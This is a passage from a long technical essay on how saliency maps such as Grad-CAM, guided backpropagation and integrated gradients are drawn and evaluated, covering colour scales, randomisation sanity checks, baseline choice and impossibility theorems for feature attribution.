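| 1 | Red | 53 | 100 |

Equal steps in the data produce steps in lightness of +59, −3, +9 and −44. The lightest colour marks a value of 0.75, so the peak is darker than the ring around it and looks like a hole in a black-and-white printout. A viewer is also likely to see edges where the lightness changes fastest, between blue and cyan and between yellow and red, even if the data change smoothly there.

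Tufte's rule about dimensions does apply to the rainbow colour map. Each cell holds a single number, but the rainbow varies both hue and lightness, and the two don't rise together. Hue also has no obvious order, so readers need a legend to tell whether green means more than cyan.

In most of the heat maps in the Grad-CAM paper's opening figure, red marks a high score for the class. In two panels, which show how the score changes when a patch of the photograph is covered, blue marks the evidence. The caption explains the switch, as Tufte's rule about labels requires. But readers have to mentally reverse the colours to see the similarity the caption points out between the Grad-CAM maps and these two panels.

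A rainbow colour scale also makes it harder to overlay the map cleanly on the photograph. It has no neutral colour for zero, so areas with a value of zero still get a blue tint. Tufte praises Minard's map of Hannibal's campaign for its colour bands, which are light and transparent enough for the type below to show through, and contrasts them with the garish tones of many modern graphics.

### The same maps as masks, contours and heat maps

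Zhao and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps from a standard classifier, ResNet-50, as heat maps, contour lines and masks. Their results show how much the form of the drawing matters, but not the effect of a rainbow colour scale, because the maps used colours that grow steadily lighter from red to yellow.

Thirty people judged each form, with nine drawings per photograph. The researchers measured how well the map fit the object by their overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

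The form of the drawing had no significant effect by itself, but it changed how strongly people responded to a better fit. When the overlap rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more of the nine contour drawings and 0.80 more of the heat maps, but only 0.44 more of the masks. The interaction between form and overlap was significant (p = 0.0009), though contours and heat maps did not differ significantly from each other. In one example, a participant accepted six of nine heat maps of a polar bear, while another accepted only three of nine masks made from the same numbers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first person discounted the faint areas around the bear and overlooked a dark band across its waist, which in the masks cut the bear in two.

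So viewers do make some use of the extra values in a heat map, which counts in its favour. Contours did about as well, although people reported that contours took more mental effort.

The type of misfit mattered more than the form of the drawing. The researchers classed a map as overshooting if it covered at least 75 percent of the object but the object filled no more than 25 percent of the highlighted area, so the highlighted area was at least three times as large as the object. On average, people accepted 4.24 of the nine overshooting drawings with contours, 3.90 with heat maps and 2.63 with masks.

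Coarse grids tend to make the highlighted region too large. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) drew boxes around the parts of Grad-CAM maps above half their range, and found that the typical box was 2.8 times as large as the radiologist's. The radiologists' boxes covered 8.2 percent of the image, or about four cells of a 7 by 7 grid. Laypeople looking at everyday objects, at least, seem to be most forgiving of oversized regions, the error Grad-CAM is most likely to make.

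### Where radiologists point and where the map peaks

Chest X-rays allow a stricter test, because radiologists can mark where a disease is. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from others. For 520 findings at Stanford Hospital, they checked whether the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists outlined. It did for 57.5 percent with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1 percent with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. When other radiologists marked the single most representative point, it fell inside the outlined area 88.8 percent of the time.

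This test considers only the position of the map's peak, so colours and scaling cannot explain the shortfall. The network may have relied on something other than the disease, the map may misrepresent what the network relied on, or the grid may be too coarse for small findings. A hit rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

It also varies widely between diseases. DenseNet-121 hit 96.4 percent of enlarged hearts at the hospital where it was trained, but only 5.3 percent of cases of thickened lung lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. The result for hearts is less impressive than it looks, because a heart is large and always in much the same place.

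Qiu applied Tufte's question, "compared to what?", by comparing each predicted box with a same-size copy moved elsewhere in the image. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position met the loosest criterion every time. On the other seven findings in the same dataset, Grad-CAM reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four, depending on the network and the measure of overlap. On a second set of X-rays, radiologists' boxes beat moved copies on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, so it is possible to pass this test.

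The results also depend on the threshold for turning a map into a box. With the same network and maps, raising it from 50 to 65 percent of the map's range shrank the typical Grad-CAM box from 2.8 to 1.36 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.1 barely changed, from 56.9 to 57.8 percent, but the share with an overlap of at least 0.5 fell from 12.3 to 5.3 percent.

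A heat map can match the radiologists' boxes more closely and still be a worse account of the network. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the classifier's map by a second map of unusual-looking areas, which comes from another network trained without disease labels. With this added information, which the classifier didn't use, PACE agreed with the boxes more often than Grad-CAM did at the loose thresholds. But when Qiu covered parts of the X-rays and measured how the classifier's score changed, PACE was the least faithful of the three methods compared.

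A heat map in a sensible place does not necessarily indicate a correct diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues tested the connection by measuring how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. Between 47 and 66 percent of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site. DenseNet-121's maps for wrong findings were about as concentrated on the chest as its maps for correct ones. Adding this measure to the network's confidence never improved the detection of errors by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The maps passed a randomisation test, which showed that they depended on what the networks had learned. But a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence, which the network usually finds in the chest.

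### The case for a coarse map

A coarse map can still be the right tool, because it is easy to read and specific to a class. Finer methods often lack that specificity. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method, gives nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog" when both animals are present. They showed 43 people such pictures and asked which of two objects each one depicted. People were right 44 percent of the time with guided backpropagation alone, and 61 percent of the time when it was multiplied by the Grad-CAM map, which added the missing class information.

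Some questions also need only a few cells to answer. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The heat maps, though blurry, were clear enough to suggest that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures while keeping the total the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 percent, which supported that interpretation.

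Small lesions pose a different problem. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a system for reading chest X-rays in Thailand, notes that standard maps of the Grad-CAM family are often diffuse and poorly aligned with lesion edges. No colour scheme will fix that, but showing the coarse grid without smoothing would at least make the limitation visible.

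The program could draw the heat map as 49 flat squares with visible borders, so that viewers don't mistake interpolation for measurement. It could also use one scale for all the images in a set, with the largest peak among them as the maximum. Weak maps would then look weak, and some would look almost blank. Clipping tries to solve this same conflict between proportion and visibility. The program could show evidence for the class in one hue that darkens or lightens steadily, and evidence against it in a second hue. In the toy example, the viewer would see two large cells counting against "dog" instead of a single red corner.

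Besides the class and its score, the legend should give the range of values the colours represent. If the network averages its channels at the end, the legend can give these values in units of the score, so that a cell marked 0.5 adds half a point. In other networks the values don't translate so simply, and the legend would have to call them approximate. In either case, a cell 32 pixels wide has room to print its value.

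## Saliency maps from networks with random weights

A heat map could show all 49 of its numbers as flat squares, with a complete legend, and still be useless if an untrained network would have produced much the same numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this fault by replacing trained networks' weights with random values and checking whether the saliency maps changed.

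### Destroying what a network has learned

A method that explains what a network learned should give a different map once the weights are random. In the cascading test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the output layer's weights, then those of the layer below as well, and so on until the whole network was random. They drew a new map at each stage. In a layer-by-layer version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

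In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. The network could only memorise these labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't depend on any real connection between images and labels.

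The largest experiments used Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The researchers randomised its weights in 17 stages. They also tested two small networks, one with convolutional layers and one without, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), and a larger network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones.

Their main measure of change was rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The researchers calculated it both with and without the signs of the attributions. For photographs they added structural similarity, which compares two maps patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges. As a check, they compared real saliency maps of 50 photographs with images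 of pure noise, and the average scores were within 0.005 of zero on every measure.

The methods behaved very differently:

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map became more disconnected |
| Gradient × image, integrated gradients | Outline of the object stayed, signs changed | Outline of the digit stayed, signs changed |
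| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed | Map changed but still marked most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues count the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, also failed. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the table suggests, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals in structural similarity as those of guided backpropagation did.

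### Guided backpropagation and the edge detector

Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient from the output back to the pixels, but replaces negative values with zero at each layer. Its maps are popular because they are crisp, while plain gradients look like static. In the X-ray experiment, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to one image using the trained network and then a copy with completely random weights, and the two maps were almost indistinguishable.

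The researchers also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector involves no network or training, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those of guided backpropagation and its variants. Because edges outline objects, a viewer who sees a bird's outline under the label "junco" may well take it as the reason for the label.

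None of this involves a mistake in the drawing. A designer could make each pixel's brightness exactly proportional to its attribution, label the class and print the scale, and the lie factor would be 1. A critic who compared the drawing with the numbers behind it, as Tufte did with the fuel-economy chart, would find nothing wrong, even though those numbers provide little information about the trained network.

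### Why the photograph shows through

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image when a simple convolutional network has random weights and enough filters. (A filter is the set of weights that a channel applies across the image.) The resulting map doesn't depend on the class. In the same network, the plain gradient is random noise.

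A network with two pixels shows how this happens. Suppose the pixels have values of 0.8 and 0.2, and 80 neurons connect them to the score. Each neuron multiplies the pixels by a pair of weights and adds the results. There are eight pairs, each shared by ten neurons: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). A neuron outputs zero if its sum is negative, so only the neurons with weights (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1) respond to this image. A coin toss for each neuron decides whether the score adds or subtracts its output. Suppose six, four, five and five of the ten neurons in those four groups, respectively, get a plus.

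The plain gradient adds the weights of the responding neurons that got a plus sign and subtracts the weights of those that got a minus sign. Most of the weights cancel, which leaves (0, −2). Guided backpropagation drops the minus neurons and gets (15, 4). In its map, the second pixel is therefore 27 percent as bright as the first, compared with 25 percent in the image itself.

Reversing every coin toss produces a network that gives the opposite score for every possible image. For this image, the score goes from −0.4 to 0.4, and the gradient becomes (0, 2). Guided backpropagation gives (15, 6), so the second pixel is 40 percent as bright as the first. Although the two networks give opposite scores, both guided backpropagation maps show a bright pixel beside a dim one, as the image does. This is because the neurons that respond are the ones whose weights resemble the image, and guided backpropagation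 adds those weights but never subtracts them.

Real convolutional networks suit this process because each filter covers only a small patch, and reproducing a small patch doesn't take many random filters. Nie and colleagues got a recognisable tabby cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters. A random network with every neuron connected to every pixel produced only noise, even with 4,096 neurons. In a random version of VGG-16, a much deeper classifier, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the cat.

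Training does change the map. The trained VGG-16's convolutional layers filtered out much of the background, so the map recovered only part of the photograph. But when Nie and colleagues kept those layers and randomised the later ones, which turn the extracted features into a choice of class, the map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly did.

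Other methods have similar trouble for a different reason. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that replace the gradient with a custom rule for passing scores backwards. Only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended properly on the later layers. Several of the failing methods pass back only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 percent of its score to the neuron directly below it and 40 percent to the other. Class A starts with its whole score on the left neuron, and class B with its whole score on the right. After one layer, the left neuron has 60 percent of A's score and 40 percent of B's. These shares become 52 and 48 percent after two layers, and 50.4 and 49.6 after three. With enough layers, every class gets the same map. The last layer can then change only the map's overall scale, which programs usually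 remove before drawing the map.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to several of these methods. They conclude that the maps show which information in the image the network used, and that viewers should not read them as scores for each pixel. This interpretation is more favourable to the maps, but it still means that they are not attributions in the usual sense.

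### When the drawing hides the change

Integrated gradients is a harder case, because its numbers changed much more than its pictures did. The method multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by an averaged gradient. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution whatever the weights. Gradient × image has the same property. About 80 percent of a typical MNIST picture is black, so the maps from any two networks are identical over most of the picture.

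Removing the signs from two saliency maps can make them look similar when they are opposed. Suppose a picture has eight black pixels and two white ones, which have a value of 1. A trained network's score has gradients of 3 and −1 at the white pixels, and a random network's score has gradients of −0.1 and 0.3. Each white pixel therefore counts for the class in one network and against it in the other. With the signs, the rank correlation between the two maps is −1. Without them, it is 0.98, because both maps are zero at the eight black pixels, and this agreement outweighs the difference at the two white ones.

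In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an early version of their work, Adebayo and colleagues reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied by repeating the test on 50 MNIST images. As they randomised the network, the rank correlation with the trained network's attributions fell to 0.0 when they kept the attributions' signs, and to about 0.4 when they dropped the signs and counted only the pixels that were not black.

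Multiplying by the image also explains why that figure stopped at 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the images by pairs of unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424. So some of the resemblance is in the attributions themselves and does not come from the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports a similar experiment with random gradients, in which the structure of the input dominated the product. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) removed the multiplication from integrated gradients, and the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels then looked random.

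The reply was largely right about the numbers. Integrated gradients does depend on the weights, and in the full version of their study, Adebayo and colleagues report that the signed correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers become random. But the pictures most people see often leave out the signs, as Captum's default drawing does. In such a picture, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3.

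The rule of proportion does help here, because an unsigned map draws attributions of −1 and 1 with the same brightness even though they differ by 2. Using a second colour to show the sign fixes this. In signed maps of the digit 8, Sundararajan and Taly could see parts of the digit flip from positive to negative as they randomised the network. The trained network's attributions followed whole strokes, while the random networks' attributions were broken up.

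Rescaling also hides differences in the sum of the attributions. With integrated gradients, this sum equals the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. In the ten-pixel example, it is 2 for the trained network and 0.2 for the random one, but the usual rescaling makes the two maps equally bright. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum approached zero as they randomised the MNIST network, and they printed it under each map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that their own rescaling ignored this property, but argued that this wouldn't affect how people perceive the pictures. They are probably right, since readers can't add up thousands of pixels by eye, but that is also a good reason to print the sum.

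It is still unclear how viewers read these pictures, even when the maps use two colours. Sundararajan and Taly say the question needs more work, and neither group asked viewers to tell a trained network's map from that of a network with random weights.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but they doubt that these experiments show guided backpropagation to be independent of it. They point out that an MNIST picture contains only one digit. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else in the picture, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the label. The two networks' maps would then match even if the method were perfect. Yona and Greenfeld argue that ImageNet photographs may have the same problem,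 since they often show a single object in the centre.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would not. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs when the network had random weights, but only the espresso after training.

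These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but they are weaker evidence that it explains a choice between classes. In the paired photographs, the label always came from the same five kinds of object, so the network could learn to filter out baboons. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' theory, in which trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the photograph appear in the map. A stricter test would use photographs in which both objects are possible labels, and compute a map for each. Selvaraju and colleagues used such pictures, of cats and dogs, and guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both animals.

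The network's design also affects the result, so a method that passes on one network may fail on another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three programs that find and label objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation did well on one of these detectors, EfficientDet-D0, and badly on another, Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation drops negative gradients at the function that replaces negative values with zero. EfficientDet-D0 does not use that function, so the method becomes the plain gradient. The study used only 15 images, but the mechanism is clear.

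### Noise passes the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also describes technical faults in the cascading test. The most serious is that a useless method can score very well. A program that draws fresh random noise every time will produce completely different maps for the trained network and the random one. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise does about as well as possible on structural similarity. Plain gradients in deep networks have much in common with noise, which may explain part of their good result.

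Another problem with starting at the top is that the lower layers stay trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark at every stage. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, which has them, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should then change little, and so would score badly on the test.

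Binder and colleagues also compared methods by blurring the regions of photographs that each one marked as most important. They blurred up to 30 regions in each of the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation beat the gradient, gradient × image and integrated gradients by a wide margin, reversing the order in the randomisation test.

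The two results are compatible. Blurring the edges of the main object is a good way to spoil a classification, so a method that finds those edges will do well on covering tests, whether or not it shows how the network chose the class. An edge detector would be a natural comparison. Zheng and colleagues likewise explain the method's success at these tests by its resemblance to the input. Covering tests also have faults, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because they feed the network odd-looking images and their results depend on how the researcher covers each region.

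The X-ray comparison still applies to guided backpropagation despite these objections. At the last stage of the cascade, no trained layers remain to preserve anything, and the maps still matched. Measurement noise can make a bad method pass, but it can't make two maps look the same. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomising a network affects the explanation, but object to using it to rank the methods that pass.

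The result of even a yes-or-no check depends on which numbers the researcher randomises. Besides its weights, a network usually has biases, constants that its neurons add to their sums. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, note that changing the output's bias raises or lowers the score without altering the gradient. The plain gradient, which passed in 2018, would fail a test that randomised only that bias.

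Recent papers take much of this criticism into account. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, still runs the cascading test but leaves out structural similarity, citing Binder and colleagues. A reporting checklist, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), treats the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

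### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem on a larger scale. It defines a dead salmon as a case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Saliency maps are its first example. Others include probes, simple classifiers used to try to read a property from a network's activations, and methods that search for the circuit responsible for some behaviour.

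Later work on sparse autoencoders supports the broader claim. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break another network's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from language models with random weights often scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

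The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to test each finding against a stated alternative, such as a network of the same design with random weights. The researcher chooses a score for how well the explanation fits, repeats the whole analysis on *B* random networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (*B* + 1)

A small p-value means that random networks seldom do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

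One experiment applied this test to BERT, a language model, using probes that tried to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer of the trained model, the probes clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Some results do pass the test. In another model, Pythia-160m, the final layers predicted the latitude and longitude of places significantly better than those of random versions did.

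The choice of alternative network depends on the claim. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the finding depends on those layers, and shuffling the labels tests whether it depends on the real task. A partly trained network can show when the finding appeared during training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting dead salmons a low bar, since an explanation that beats every random network may still be one of several that fit equally well.

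The comparison with the salmon is imperfect for saliency maps because a dead salmon has no thoughts about photographs, whereas a random network does compute a score from the pixels. A faithful method should describe that computation correctly, so a sensible-looking map of a random network is not a failure in itself, as Yona and Greenfeld's digits show. A method fails if it gives the same map for two networks that compute different things. For attribution, the paper suggests scoring the correlation between the attributions and the effects of changing the input, but a faithful method could score well on the random networks too. Comparing the maps directly is more informative here.

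### A random network beside the trained one

A single saliency map, like the two-year chart of Connecticut's traffic deaths that Tufte criticised, gives the viewer too little to compare it with. A viewer who sees a bright outline around a bird can't tell how much of it would appear without training. Placing a map from a network with random weights beside it provides the most important answer to Tufte's question "Compared to what?", because the photograph, the saliency method and the network's design stay the same and only the learning is missing.

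The natural way to present this comparison is a row of small multiples, all made from one photograph. The row would show saliency maps from the trained network, a copy with a random output layer, and several copies with entirely random weights, because one random network might be unusual. It could end with the output of an edge detector. All the saliency maps should use the same two colours, one for positive attributions and one for negative. The photograph should contain at least two objects that the network can recognise, so that a faithful map is likely to differ from an outline of everything in view.

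The scale needs more care than in an ordinary row of small multiples. On a common scale, a random network's map may look black only because its weights are small, and a method such as guided backpropagation would then appear to pass. The designer can instead scale each map separately and print under it the class score, the largest attribution and, for integrated gradients, the sum of the attributions, so that differences in magnitude remain visible.

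If the maps in the row look alike, the viewer has good reason not to treat the first one as evidence of what the network learned, at least for that photograph. A difference between them meets only a minimum requirement, since a picture of noise would also differ from the other maps. The comparison takes little computation because the random copies need no training, and a reader can judge it without knowing how the method works.

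## One prediction with several correct maps

Two saliency methods can both pass the randomisation tests, which check that a map depends on what the network has learned, and still produce different maps of the same prediction. Often neither map is wrong, because the methods measure different things. The lie factor is no help until people agree which set of attributions counts as the data.

### Three maps of one multiplication

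Suppose a network takes in two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and multiplies them to get its score:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

Both pixels in the image are white, so the score is 1. The gradient at each pixel equals the value of the other, as with pixels *b* and *c* of the toy network, so the gradient map is (1, 1).

Integrated gradients, the method behind the fireboat maps, needs a baseline as well as an image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of pixel *i* as

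IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the pixel's average gradient as the baseline fades into the image along a straight line. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients, usually at 20 to 300 points.

With a black baseline, (0, 0), both pixels equal α at every point on the line. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.5 along the line, and x₁ rises by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. The attribution for x₂ is also 0.5.

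With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ starts white and never changes, so its attribution is 0. The value of x₂ rises from 0 to 1 with a gradient of 1 throughout, so its attribution is 1.

| Method and baseline | Attributions | Sum | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, no baseline | (1, 1) | 2 | The effect of a very small change to each pixel |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | Each pixel's share of the rise in score from an all-black image |
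| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | Each pixel's share of the rise in score from an image where only x₁ is white |

The rule that these attributions add up to the difference in score between image and baseline is called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Both integrated-gradients maps pass the completeness check, since 0.5 + 0.5 and 0 + 1 equal 1 − 0. The check can expose a mistake in the calculation, but it can't show which baseline to use. The gradient map adds up to 2, which is not a fault, because a gradient doesn't divide the change in output among the inputs.

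Suppose a designer draws the two pixels equally bright. The drawing is proportional to the first two maps. In the third map, the attribution falls by 100 percent from x₂ to x₁ while the brightness in the drawing stays the same, so the lie factor relative to that map is 0. All three calculations are correct, and nothing in the network makes one of them the true size of the effect.

### The case for a baseline

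The gradient needs no baseline, but it can be zero for an input that determines the whole score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network whose score equals its single input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 2, a slight change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the entire score of 1 to the input.

Real classifiers' scores also flatten out in this way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, faded a baseline into a photograph and plotted the score that Inception V4, an image classifier, gave the correct class. The score rose early and then hardly changed, so the gradient at the final photograph gives little information about how the network reached that score.

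The straight line from baseline to image is also a choice. In the multiplication example, a path from (0, 0) that brightens x₁ first and then x₂ gives (0, 1), and the reverse order gives (1, 0). *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that every such path keeps completeness and the method's other formal properties, except possibly symmetry. Symmetry, the main argument for the straight line, requires that two pixels with the same role and the same values get the same attribution.

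Another approach, the Shapley value, averages each input's effect on the score over all the orders in which the inputs could change. For the multiplication it agrees with integrated gradients from black, but the two can differ. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0), and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because the first input is smaller all along the line. The Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5), because the score rises only once both inputs have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

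Some researchers hoped to settle such questions with axioms and claimed that integrated gradients is unique, but others later found counterexamples to their claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and shows that other sets of axioms do single the method out. Such a proof identifies a formula, but the user still has to supply the baseline.

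### What a black baseline hides

Black is the usual baseline for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because it contains no objects and normally gets a score near zero. But with this baseline, black pixels get no attribution, even when the network relies on them. In Sturmfels and colleagues' map for a killer whale, the black parts stayed dark. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had ignored them.

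In their medical example, a network predicts health risks from inputs that include a patient's blood sugar, and the programmer uses zero as the baseline for every input. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would be in mortal danger, and the network may correctly predict this because of the blood sugar. Yet the blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, because it equals the baseline.

Changing to a white baseline only moves the blind spot to white pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore tried several other baselines, each with its own drawback:

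- The image furthest from the photograph in colour has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent missing information.
- A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance and hides them, so the user has to average over many noisy baselines.
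- Photographs from the training data are realistic, but they also require averaging, and the attributions take longer to settle.

Even the phrase "zero baseline" is ambiguous. Programmers often subtract the dataset's average from images before feeding them to a network, so zero stands for the average colour rather than black. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested a similar shift. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same, but some methods gave different attributions.

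For example, suppose a one-pixel network computes the score 2x and the pixel is 0.5. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients attributes 1 to the pixel. A second network takes the same pixel with 1 added and computes 2(x − 1), so its input is 1.5 and its score is the same. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients attributes 3 to its pixel. The two maps agree again if the second network's baseline is also raised by 1.

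A baseline should not be chosen because its map looks best, since a good-looking map can be wrong about the network. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct answer. A network trained on these images got more than 99 percent right, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A version of integrated gradients with training images as baselines marked the corner, while an edge detector neatly traced the digit, as a person would expect.

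### What attributions cannot reveal about changes

Many viewers want to know whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, or change it at all, which is more definite than the pixel's share of the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods can't reliably provide this information.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that when a score is a sum of functions of one pixel each, the method gives each pixel the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole network. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

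Suppose two networks each take a single pixel as input. Both give a score of 0 when the pixel is black and 0.5 when it is 0.8, its value in the image. As the pixel rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the first network's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With a black baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for both networks. A viewer who sees the pixel highlighted in the map therefore can't tell whether brightening it in the image would raise or lower the score.

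Conversely, if the first network gave black a score of 0.5 instead of 0, the attribution would be zero, although the score would be just as sensitive as before to small changes in the pixel around its actual value. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, because a network could depend on only one of them.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The pixel can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
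2. The possible networks are varied enough to combine any given behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it.

Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. A black pixel with a black baseline doesn't meet the first, but its attribution is uninformative anyway because integrated gradients always assigns the pixel zero attribution.

To state the result, suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls near the pixel's current value. Let Spec be the user's chance of correctly answering "rises", taken for whichever rising network makes that chance smallest. Let Sens be the same worst-case chance of correctly answering "falls". Then, for any rule the user might follow,

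Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both Sens and Spec. Someone who always answers "falls" gets a Sens of 1 and a Spec of 0. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination than these. The same holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as "changes" and "doesn't change". Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the result to groups of pixels.

This is a worst-case result, and training might seldom produce the networks that the proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three image datasets and five tabular datasets. They trained ten networks on each, varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on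 the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images.
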